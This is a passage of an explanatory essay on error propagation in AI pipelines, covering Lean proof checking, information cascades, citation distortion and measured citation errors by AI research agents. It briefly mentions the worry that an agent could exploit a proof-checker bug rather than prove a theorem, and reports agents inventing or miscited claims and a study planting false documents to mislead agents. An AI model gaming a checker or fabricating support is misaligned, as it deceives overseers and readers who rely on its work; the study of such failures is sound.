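A Lean proof breaks down into inferences so small that a program can check each one against a fixed set of rules. MAKER also splits work into tiny steps, but it uses votes rather than rules to settle each one. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean relies on one small program, the kernel, to check every proof. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however many wrong turns they took.

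The kernel is software and can have bugs, so Lean's developers recommend checking important proofs with several kernels by different programmers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner writes that this worked well for years, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and a number of bugs were found in the kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked to.

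One response was con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if the set theory behind it is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), points out that the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still introduce an error. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, which uses a different compiler. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug. The two programs are therefore nearly independent checks on each other, at least for compiler errors. Users must still trust Lean's official kernel, because it checked the proof about con-leche.

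The Riemann hypothesis proof went through several of these checkers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), an outside mathematician's record of the checks, reports that the official kernel accepted all 175,187 files and that nanoda, a separately written kernel, found no errors. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records a nanoda run that took only about 28 minutes. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. This isn't a worry because the verdicts came from the kernels rather than from Claude, and dozens of other people compiled the files and got the same result.

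### What the proof checker leaves to people

Lean's proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, given Lean's basic axioms, but not that the statement expresses the theorem people had in mind. If someone leaves a condition out of a definition, a hard conjecture can become an easy one, and the checker will correctly accept a proof of the easy version.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people had settled this point beforehand. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, more than a year before the proof appeared. Experts in number theory and in Lean vetted the statement, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly. People therefore had to judge only one short statement and the definitions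 behind it, and machines could check the 17 million lines.

The correspondence is not always so close. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that three papers without such code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a kernel catches. But according to a passage of the same post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code lack a formal statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

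The thermostat error was of the same kind. A program could confirm that the 14% appears in the cited paper and that the writer's sum is right, but someone would still have to notice that the figure does not answer the council's question about the whole city.

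## The case that later agents copy earlier ones: information cascades

Voting removes errors only if the voters do not copy one another. But in many pipelines, an agent sees earlier agents' decisions before making its own. A second reviewer may read the first reviewer's verdict, and a worker may check a shared message board before picking an approach. Two economic models from 1992 show how agents that reason well can then stop using their own evidence, so agreement among a hundred agents may reflect no more evidence than the first few had.

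The economist Abhijit Banerjee devised one of the models. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) developed the other and illustrated it with a manuscript submitted to one journal after another. A referee who cannot judge the manuscript perfectly should take an earlier rejection as a bad sign. By the third journal, two known rejections may outweigh the referee's own opinion. If so, the fourth referee learns nothing new from the third rejection.

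An information cascade begins when an agent's best choice no longer depends on its private evidence. Herding is the wider term for agents converging because they see one another's choices. People may also herd because they fear punishment for dissent or like to conform, but agents in a cascade are only trying to be right.

### How two choices can settle the matter

Suppose several agents decide in turn whether to accept or reject the same claim, which is as likely to be true as false. Each agent has one private signal, such as its own reading of a document, which points to the right answer with probability p. The signals err independently. Each agent sees all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

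By Bayes' rule, each signal that the claim is true multiplies the odds of its being true by p/(1 − p), and each signal that it is false divides them by the same amount. Only the difference between the two counts therefore matters. If d is the number of "true" signals minus the number of "false" ones, then:

odds that the claim is true = [p/(1 − p)]^d

Let p be 70%, so each signal changes the odds by a factor of 7/3. The claim is false, but the first two agents happen to receive "true" signals.

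The first agent has only its own signal, so it accepts. The second can infer the first agent's signal from that choice. If the second agent's signal were "false", the two signals would cancel out, and it would reject, because in this version of the model a tied agent follows its own signal. Its acceptance therefore shows that its signal was "true". Everyone now knows of two "true" signals, which put the odds in favor of "true" at 49 to 9, or a probability of 84.5%.

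The third agent receives a "false" signal. Dividing 49/9 by 7/3 leaves odds of 7 to 3 that the claim is true, so the agent accepts the claim despite its own evidence. It would also have accepted after a "true" signal. The fourth agent can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third agent's choice and starts from the same odds of 49 to 9. It accepts too, as does every agent after it.

If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. At p = 70%, the first two agree 58% of the time, and 98.7% of rows are in a cascade by the time ten agents have chosen. The first pair to agree decides the outcome for everyone else, so the chance of a wrong cascade is:

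P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

For p = 70% this is 0.09 / 0.58, or 15.5%, however many agents follow. A majority of 11 agents that choose independently is wrong 7.8% of the time, a majority of 25 is wrong 1.7% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong about once in 77,000 cases. A thousand agents that see one another's choices are therefore about as reliable as a majority vote of five independent agents.

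| Accuracy of each signal (p) | Wrong cascade, tied agents follow their own signal | Wrong cascade, tied agents toss a coin | Wrong majority among 11 isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30.8% | 36.8% | 24.7% |
| 70% | 15.5% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 5.9% | 14.3% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 0.03% |

Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that an agent tosses a coin when its evidence is evenly balanced. Cascades are then wrong more often, because the second agent's choice may have come from a coin toss and so carries less information.

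In the two-rate model, a cascade reduces both the error rate per step and the correction rate to zero. Later agents copy the earlier choice whether it is right or wrong, so after the first few agents, making the row longer doesn't change the chance that the last agent is wrong.

But copying can make the result look much more certain than it is. An overseer that counts ten acceptances as ten independent signals would put the odds at nearly 4,800 to 1, a probability of 99.98%, when the true probability is still 84.5%.

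The order of the signals also matters. If the first two are "true" and the next eight are "false", all ten agents accept a claim that eight of them have evidence against. If two of the "false" signals come first instead, all ten reject it. Early luck may have had a similar effect in an experiment with song downloads, where quite different songs became popular in separate groups of listeners who could see earlier choices.

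### What prevents a cascade

The simplest remedy is to let agents see earlier agents' signals as well as their choices. In the example, the fifth agent would then know of two "true" signals and three "false" ones, including its own, and would reject the claim. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that agents that can see all earlier signals eventually settle on the right answer. These agents also end up agreeing with one another, so agreement alone does not show that a cascade has occurred.

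Finely graded choices can have the same effect. If each agent reports a probability instead of a verdict, the first reports 70% or 30%, depending on its signal. After a 70%, the second reports 84.5% or 50%. Every report reveals the agent's signal, so the evidence keeps accumulating.

Adding a few options may not be enough, and can even do harm. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues give agents evenly spaced options from 0 (false) to 1 (true), with a penalty equal to the squared distance from the truth. Suppose signals are 70% accurate and agents can choose "unsure", halfway between accept and reject. The first agent's expected penalty is 0.30 if it follows its signal, but always 0.25 if it chooses "unsure". It therefore chooses "unsure" whatever its signal, and so does every later agent. The typical error (the root mean square distance from the truth) rises from about 0.39 with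 two options to 0.5 with three. With five options it falls below 0.2. But when signals are only 51% accurate, even 49 options are no better than three.

Grading helps only if a near miss earns some reward. In Banerjee's model, agents look for a number between 0 and 1 and are rewarded only for an exact hit. Some receive no signal, and others receive one that is either exactly right or pure noise, without knowing which. Copying an earlier answer may hit the target, but shifting that answer slightly towards one's own signal almost certainly misses. Wrong cascades therefore occur even though agents can choose any number in the range. An agent asked for one exact figure, such as the gas saving in the thermostat briefing, is in a similar position.

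A third escape is possible if signals have no upper limit on their strength. In the basic model, no signal can change the odds by more than a factor of 7/3. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen (2000) considered signals that are usually weak but occasionally as strong as one likes. Some later agent may then receive evidence strong enough to overturn the consensus, however confident the row has become. Its dissent is informative because the others know that only strong evidence could have caused it. Smith and Sørensen proved that agents eventually learn the truth if signals are unbounded, but can settle on the wrong answer if they are bounded.

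"Eventually" may be a very long time, since the decisive signals can be extremely rare. The result also depends on signals being free. Bikhchandani and colleagues write that if getting a signal costs even a little, agents eventually stop getting them, and learning stops whether or not signals are unbounded.

New public information can break a cascade. If a public signal as accurate as one agent's private signal points to "false" after two acceptances, it cancels one of them. An agent whose own signal is also "false" then has equal evidence on both sides, and rejects. This holds however many agents have already accepted, because only the first two acceptances carried any information.

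This is why cascades are fragile in theory. They begin as soon as the evidence outweighs one signal, and the evidence gets no stronger after that. Conformity enforced by punishment, by contrast, usually becomes harder to break as more people conform. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often rows of 1,000 agents would end in the correct cascade if their signals were 75% accurate. The share was 81% without public information, 86% with an average of one public signal per 1,000 agents, and 98% with an average of ten.

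A public signal that arrives before anyone has chosen can do harm instead. If it is slightly more accurate than a private signal, the first agent follows it regardless of its own evidence, and so does every later agent. At p = 70%, this raises the error rate from 15.5% to nearly 30%. An expert who goes first has the same effect. A pipeline that lets its best model answer first, in view of the others, may therefore do worse than a pipeline of ordinary models with equal accuracy. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, avoided this problem by voting in reverse order of seniority.

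A better-informed agent later in the chain can break a cascade, but at p = 70% its own evidence has to be more than 84.5% accurate to outweigh the first two acceptances. It also has to realise that the later acceptances add no information. If it treated ten acceptances as ten independent signals, it would follow them unless its own evidence was more than 99.98% accurate.

### People copy less than the model predicts

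Economists have tested the model in laboratories since the 1990s. In each round of the experiment in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997), six participants took turns guessing which of two urns was in use. Each heard the earlier guesses and privately saw one draw from the urn, which indicated the correct urn two times in three. In 64% of rounds, a cascade formed and nobody broke it. But participants whose draw contradicted a cascade followed their own draw more than a quarter of the time.

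Six guesses are too few to show how long a cascade lasts. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports the same game with rows of 20 and 40 people, who earned $1 for a correct guess and 10 cents for a wrong one. The draws were right either 56% or 67% of the time. In theory, practically every row should have ended in one unbroken cascade, but only 8 of the 116 rows of 40 people did. In most rows, cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, on average three or more times.

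Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% held a draw that contradicted it, so their dissent was informative, and people who came after them often went back to using their own draws. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct about 21% of the time, whereas correct cascades that broke gave way to wrong ones less than 6% of the time. Over a long row, this difference makes correct cascades more likely. However, correction was slow because most broken wrong cascades were followed by another wrong one.

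Goeree and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people make mistakes, but make them less often the more they stand to lose. Someone whose own draw agrees with the cascade has more to lose by breaking it than someone whose draw contradicts it, and so breaks it less often. Each choice therefore reveals a little about the draw behind it, and beliefs converge on the truth if the row is long enough. If everyone reasoned perfectly, nobody would break the cascade and learning would stop completely.

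Cascades lasted longer when the private evidence was better. In one extra session, with draws that were right 75% of the time, 28 of 30 rows of 20 people had a cascade that never broke. This single session suggests that fairly accurate agents may correct one another less than less accurate ones do. They would also start fewer wrong cascades, with about 10% of cascades wrong at 75% accuracy.

Weizsacker (2008), in *Do we follow others when we should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that people rely too much on their own evidence. On average, they went against it only when the odds that it was wrong were greater than 2 to 1, though they should have done so at anything above even odds. When copying was the better choice, they earned 53% of what they could have, hardly more than by guessing at random.

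That estimate probably overstated the bias. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) noted that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told participants the true accuracy. They recalculated the results with the true values, using 30,683 decisions from a largely overlapping set of experiments. Where copying was better, people copied 60% of the time, up from 44% in the earlier analysis, and earned 87% of the possible amount. They switched to copying when the odds in its favour were about 1.6 to 1. People still favoured their own evidence, but less than the earlier analysis had found, and this cost them little.

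People who trust their own evidence too much also help those who come later, because their choices reveal that evidence. Incentives to conform can remove this benefit. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the urn experiment, added a version that rewarded people for conforming, and observed substantial cascades in that version. An AI reviewer trained to match other reviewers' verdicts might face a similar incentive.

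### A herding theorem for language-model agents

Language models may not share this human stubbornness. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) instead prove what happens if agents built on language models follow Bayes' rule exactly.

Their agents have two parts. A language model reads a private text and reduces it to a simple observation, such as whether the text contains hate speech. A second component, which they call a Bayesian engine, uses Bayes' rule to combine that observation with a public belief based on earlier agents' choices, then picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Later agents see the action and update the public belief by the same rule.

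By the theorem, such agents will enter an information cascade after a finite number of steps with probability 1, and all take the same action from then on. This holds if there are finitely many possible states, observations and actions, each agent gets a new observation, and the agents know how reliable the observations are. In the basic version, each agent's observation is private, but every later agent can see its action.

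In a second version, each agent also sees the observations of the previous L agents and can ignore those agents' actions. A cascade still follows, because any fixed number of observations provides only limited evidence. Suppose observations are 80% accurate and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An agent with only its own observation ignores it once the public belief in one answer passes 80%. If the agent can also see the previous agent's observation, the public belief has to pass 94% before it ignores both. Sharing a few observations therefore delays the cascade and makes it more likely to be correct, but does not prevent it.

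A corollary covers a "word of mouth" arrangement, which looks more like a chain. Only the first agent in each group reads a new text. It then writes a text for the second agent, which writes one for the third, and so on. Jain and Krishnamurthy show that these agents also end up in a cascade.

They illustrate the theorem with agents that use Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to judge whether a user spreads hate speech. The model's observations were 80% accurate. Two runs with different starting beliefs both ended in cascades, one of them on the wrong verdict. Two runs are too few to show how often cascades are wrong, and the theorem doesn't give that probability either.

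The theorem is also limited evidence about ordinary AI agents. It applies to agents that weigh their observations against earlier choices using Bayes' rule, and the researchers built a separate component to do that. A language model that simply reads other agents' verdicts in a prompt may give them too much or too little weight, and only experiments can show which.

### Where a pipeline differs from the model

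Agents in the model pass on only their choices, while agents in a pipeline can also pass on their reasons. If a reviewer quotes the passage it relied on, the next reviewer sees the signal itself, and evidence can accumulate. But a message such as "figures consistent and sourced" contains no more evidence than "accept". Reasons can make matters worse if an agent that merely followed the others writes a new justification, because a later agent may mistake it for new evidence.

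In the cascade model, every agent has some evidence of its own. The writer in the thermostat pipeline had no evidence of its own about the 14%, so it was not in a cascade, and telling it to think for itself would not have helped. The experiments in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* fit the model better, because those agents had evidence against the error. Whether it was reasonable for them to follow the earlier agent anyway depends on how reliable that agent was.

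The model best fits a mesh or a shared message board. In a strict chain, an agent may see only the previous agent's choice, in which case it never sees the lead of two that starts a cascade. If it also has its own signal, then at p = 70% the choice and the signal are each right 70% of the time, and it follows its signal whenever they conflict. The last agent is therefore still wrong 30% of the time, compared with 15.5% in a cascade. Seeing more choices makes agents more accurate at first, but it eventually stops them from learning.

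The economic models also assume that each agent cares only about its own choice and ignores the value of its evidence to later agents. The designer of a pipeline can instead tell early agents to report what they found even when it would not change their verdict, or keep them from seeing one another's answers.

Finally, agents can look things up. A reviewer that opens the cited paper gets much stronger evidence than a 70% signal and can break a cascade at once. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how confident the agent already is. After two acceptances at p = 70%, another 70% signal has no value because it cannot change the agent's choice. A conclusive look-up raises the chance of being right from 84.5% to 100%, so it is worth 15.5% of the value of a correct answer, but only 1% if the agent is already 99% confident. An agent that weighs effort against benefit will therefore stop checking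 once the others seem reliable enough, and it will stop too early if it mistakes copied verdicts for independent ones.

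## The case that repetition gives claims false authority: citation distortion

Agents in the cascade model know how earlier choices came about, so they can work out which ones carry evidence, but readers of ordinary documents usually can't. A claim that appears in fifty papers, each citing a source for it, seems well supported even if every citation leads back to one experiment. Scientific papers are useful for studying this problem because their references show who relied on whom, often over decades.

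### A protein in muscle fibres

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease. Many specialists believed that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces how this belief spread. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected every English-language paper in PubMed that addressed the claim and recorded which papers each one cited for it. The resulting network had 242 papers and 675 citations.

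Greenberg then compared how often later authors cited ten papers that contained experimental data. Four of the ten supported the claim. All four came from the same laboratory and gave no count of the affected muscle fibres, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data.

The other six papers weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of them, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. They reported no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands. Two more, from the laboratory that produced the supportive papers, reported that the precursor of β amyloid also appears in regenerating muscle in other diseases, so little can be concluded from finding it in this one.

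The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, and the six critical papers received 6%. The laboratory never cited one of its own critical papers again, although it cited other data papers on β amyloid 104 times. Later authors left out the critical data, and nobody published a rebuttal of them.

### Bias, amplification and invention

One of the three kinds of distortion Greenberg describes is citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. For example, 17 papers used animals or cell cultures as models of the disease, and 31 of their 32 citations to the experimental data went to the four supportive papers. Greenberg also simulated a network in which authors who made the claim also cited comparable critical papers. Five of the six critical papers then ranked among the authorities, which suggests that selective citation was enough to make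 the evidence look one-sided.

Amplification is the growth of apparent support for a claim through papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to the next. For example, if a review cites four experiments and ten later papers cite the review, there are 14 citations but 54 paths. The later papers add 50 of those paths without adding any data, because each has one path to the review and four more through it to the experiments.

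Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations of the β amyloid claim grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. One review article lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%.

Invention is the creation of a fact through citation. One data paper suggested that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it as evidence that the deposits come before other damage, presenting a hypothesis as fact without any new experiment. Authors used 37 citations to support statements about this timing, but nine were to papers that didn't mention timing.

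Greenberg uses the term citation diversion for citing a paper but changing its meaning, and he counts it as a form of invention. One of the critical papers found no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and found it in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Within ten years, those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

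Greenberg studied why people believed the claim, not whether it was true, and a single claim can't show how common the pattern is. Other researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. According to *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, 51 studies of an operation to remove lung tumours mostly cited one another, and only two citations went to an article that questioned whether the operation works. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, published in 2025, traced a statistic about water through 2,926 documents, looking for chains of citations that end in a document that gives no source for the statistic or doesn't mention it.

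### How often citations misstate their source

Medical researchers have checked citations against their sources since the 1980s. They call it a quotation error when a source does not support the statement that cites it. An early study gave the example of a minor error in which authors wrote of "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major error, the source does not support the claim at all.

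*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of references had a quotation error and 11.9% had a major one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations. Its estimates were lower, at 16.9% for all errors and 8.0% for major ones.

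The older figure was higher because many of the studies behind it had divided the number of errors by the number of references, although authors cite each reference about 1.6 times on average. Dividing by the number of quotations instead gives an error rate of 17.0% for the original 28 studies, and the pooled data show no improvement since the 1980s. The new figure may be too low, because Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations in 22 studies, and the other 24 give an average of 21.5%.

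These rates describe one step from a source to a paper that cites it. If each retelling seriously distorted the previous one 8% of the time, and nobody returned to the original, a claim would have a 34% chance of serious distortion after five retellings. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 5.3% of quotations are second-hand, citing a review instead of the original research.

### Five sentences about opioids

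The best-known example of a lost caveat comes from a five-sentence letter that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1980. Two Boston researchers had reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 received at least one narcotic. Among those 11,882, they found only four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it. The letter concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no such history.

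In 2017 Leung and colleagues examined the 608 publications that had cited the letter. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports that 72% used it as evidence that patients on opioids rarely become addicted, and 81% did not mention that its patients were in hospital. One author wrote in 1998 that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Others called the letter a study, although it did not describe methods or doses.

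David Juurlink, who led the analysis, told CBS News that the letter was the key publication that helped manufacturers persuade doctors that addiction was not a concern. The letter's influence on prescribing is hard to separate from other causes. Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year the opioid OxyContin came on the market, and the drug's maker later pleaded guilty to misrepresenting its risks. The citation counts support only the narrower claim that most authors who cited the letter applied a finding about hospital patients to people it did not cover.

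### When tests make a false claim more believable

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, use a mathematical model to show that new experiments can entrench a false claim instead of exposing it if researchers publish mainly the results that support the claim.

In the model, researchers test one claim again and again. A test of a false claim wrongly supports it with probability α, and a test of a true claim wrongly contradicts it with probability β. Researchers publish every positive result but only a share ρ of the negative ones. Readers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule without knowing that negative results are missing. They accept the claim as fact, or reject it, once they are confident enough. If the claim is false, the share of published tests that support it is:

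α / [α + (1 − α)ρ]

Suppose the false positive rate α is 5% and the false negative rate β is 40%. A published positive result then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12 (60% divided by 5%), and a negative one divides them by about 2.4 (95% divided by 40%). One positive result therefore has almost as much weight as three negative ones, and belief tends to rise if more than about 26% of published results are positive.

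If 5% of tests of a false claim come out positive, 1,000 tests will give 50 positive and 950 negative results. If researchers publish all the positive results but only 10% of the negative ones, readers see 50 positive and 95 negative results. With 34% of the published results positive, readers tend to become convinced of the false claim. If researchers instead publish 20% of the negative results, readers see 190 of them, so only 21% of published results are positive and belief tends to fall. Nissen and colleagues conclude that, at these error rates and with strict standards of proof, a false claim is likely to become an accepted fact unless researchers publish negative results at a rate at least 20% as high as the rate for positive ones.

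Real publication rates for negative results can be lower than that. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative.

Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim does not help when too few negative results are published, because each additional paper tends to push belief in the wrong direction. Publishing more negative results as a claim gains acceptance works much better. Nissen and colleagues point out that their model suits modest claims that rest on one or two dozen studies, not conclusions such as the link between smoking and cancer, which have survived far more scrutiny.

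### After a retraction

A journal that retracts a paper cannot reach everyone who has already relied on it. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in which biomedical authors cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

Retraction does not always reduce citations. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that, among retracted articles with at least one citation, about 30% received more citations after retraction than before. These raw counts are hard to interpret because a paper retracted soon after publication has had little time to collect citations beforehand. In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, the median number of citations fell from 4 before retraction to 1 afterwards, and putting the word "retraction" in an article's title made no significant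 difference.

Publicity may help more. *The Lancet* retracted a paper by Wakefield and colleagues linking vaccination to autism, one of the most discussed frauds in medicine, partially in 2004 and fully in 2010. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 38% of works that cited the paper between 2005 and 2010 mentioned the partial retraction. It took years for such mentions to become routine. In 2018, 89% of citing works (54 of 61) mentioned one of the two retractions.

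### The same distortions in messages between agents

In the thermostat briefing, the summariser dropped the condition that the 14% saving applied only to the worst-insulated houses. Most authors who cited the opioid letter made the same mistake when they left out that its patients were in hospital. In Greenberg's terms this is citation diversion, because the reference is real but the citation misstates its meaning.

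Amplification begins when a later agent cites the summary as its source. Suppose the council files the briefing in a shared database, and another team of agents uses it the following year for a housing plan. The plan cites the briefing, a press release cites the plan, and a third team finds all three documents. All three give the figure, but it comes from a single measurement.

Agents can also turn a hypothesis into a fact. If the paper says that savings "may continue" after the first winter, one agent may write in a summary that they "are expected to continue", and another may include ten years of savings in a budget. Each message differs only slightly from the one before, so a reviewer who compares neighbouring messages may see nothing wrong.

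Citation bias is harder to spot because no sentence has to be false. A searcher told to find evidence that thermostats save gas might return one favourable trial and omit two that found no saving. Every later agent could then report its input accurately and still pass on the bias. The model by Nissen and colleagues applies here too. If agents post a message only when they find support for a claim, the others never learn how many searches found nothing, and more searching makes a false claim look stronger.

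An overseer can also mistake three agents' reports of one document for three independent confirmations. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and each document is right 80% of the time. Three independent documents that support the claim put the odds at 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of 98.5%. If three agents all read the same document, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%, and would stay there if a hundred more agents read it. Having three readers protects against misreading, because two can outvote one, but not against a mistake in the document itself.

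### How accurately AI research agents cite

Many AI companies now offer "deep research" systems, in which one or more agents search the web and write a long report with references. *ReportBench* (2025) distinguishes references to real sources that do not support the statement from references to sources that do not exist.

Four studies from 2026 measured these failures:

- Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten models and agents cited. They counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy.
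- Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had a language model compare the claims in reports by 14 models with the pages they cited.
- *OpenBioRQ* (2026) used a similar judge for 4,863 citations by biomedical agents.
- Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems in which several agents pass their findings along.

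| Study | Source missing | Claim without support |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 3–13% of addresses probably never existed | Not measured |
| Onweller and colleagues, leading commercial models | Up to 6% of links did not work | 23–61% of cited claims |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 0.7% invented | 15.9% of citations to real sources |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Not reported separately | 41%, 72% and 93% of sentences that needed a citation |

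The figures in the last column are probably too high as estimates of false or unfounded claims. The judge in *OpenBioRQ* read only titles and abstracts, so it could miss support in the body of a paper. Onweller and colleagues gave their relevance judge only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact-checking judge had the same extract, it would have marked claims as unsupported when the evidence came later on the page. Hirsch and colleagues' figure also includes sentences with no citation, which may still be true.

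Even so, invented sources are much rarer than real sources that do not support the claims they are cited for. An overseer that only checked whether links open would approve nearly all of the leading models' citations, including many that do not support the claims.

A smaller share of the models' claims were supported when the models were allowed to search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many passages.

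Hirsch and colleagues found more direct evidence for this by comparing each agent's output with its input. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. In AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, summaries of several search results had mistakes in 62% of sentences, and the notes that another agent wrote from such material had mistakes in 71%. The mistakes include missing or incomplete citations and invented content. The automated method gave the same label as human annotators only 76% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain.

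Some errors then spread through the whole system. In one AI-Q run, a search agent invented a claim and two later agents passed it on unchanged. In others, agents copied statistics word for word from one another, along with a citation that had never supported them. Another system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited its own agents' notes in the final report instead of the original documents, as an author might cite a review for someone else's experiment.

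A false source can mislead agents even if they cite it correctly. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, created 5,933 credible-looking documents with false conclusions and introduced them into the work of research agents. Models asked to verify the documents consistently recognised them as misleading, but agents could still adopt their false conclusions during a long investigation. Checks before and after the research reduced this but did not stop it.

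Invented references have also entered the scientific literature that agents search. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cited works that do not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 such papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

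These references are still rare, and they cluster in a few papers. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 in four AI survey papers and none in 46 others. But peer reviewers had read many of the affected papers and missed these references.

### Where scientists and agents differ

Scientists have career reasons to repeat a popular claim. Greenberg points out that a grant application needs a strong hypothesis based on the published literature, and that journals prefer positive results. He obtained nine funded proposals on β amyloid from the US National Institutes of Health, and eight of them contained citation bias or invention. Agents have no careers to protect, but training could teach them to favor confident, well-referenced answers if people or other models rate those more highly.

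On the other hand, scientists have rivals who may check their claims. Three independent laboratories looked for β amyloid and published what they found, though few people cited them. In a pipeline of AI agents, no agent looks for contrary evidence unless someone assigns it that task.

Agents can also recheck sources much faster than people can. A scientist may need days to read every paper cited in a review, which helps explain why quotation errors have not declined in forty years. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their own citations. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds.

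A citation needs a working link to a source that supports the claim. Paywalls or blocks on automated visitors left 10% to 20% of addresses unresolved. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more reading, but simple changes may help there too. When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's lead agent not to use information without a citation, the share of properly supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. Separately, giving that agent the original excerpts instead of another agent's notes raised the share to 69.7%. Both gains are only slightly larger than the standard errors of about four points, so they need confirmation on more questions.

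A pipeline is also easier to correct than a scientific literature. Greenberg had to search 766 papers by hand to trace how one belief spread, whereas a program can trace a claim through a pipeline's stored messages. Once someone corrects the summary about thermostats, the later agents can run again from that point and produce a briefing without the £14 million figure. Nobody can rerun forty years of medical papers in this way, and rerunning the agents won't correct copies of the council's briefing that have already left the pipeline.

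## Do AI agents give up their own judgement when they see others' answers?

In theory, agents that reason perfectly stop using their own evidence once enough others agree, while people in laboratory experiments keep using theirs for longer. Language models might do either. Reading one another's messages will make a team more accurate if its agents keep their correct answers and give up their wrong ones, but if they follow any majority, the team will stay with whichever answer first gains one.

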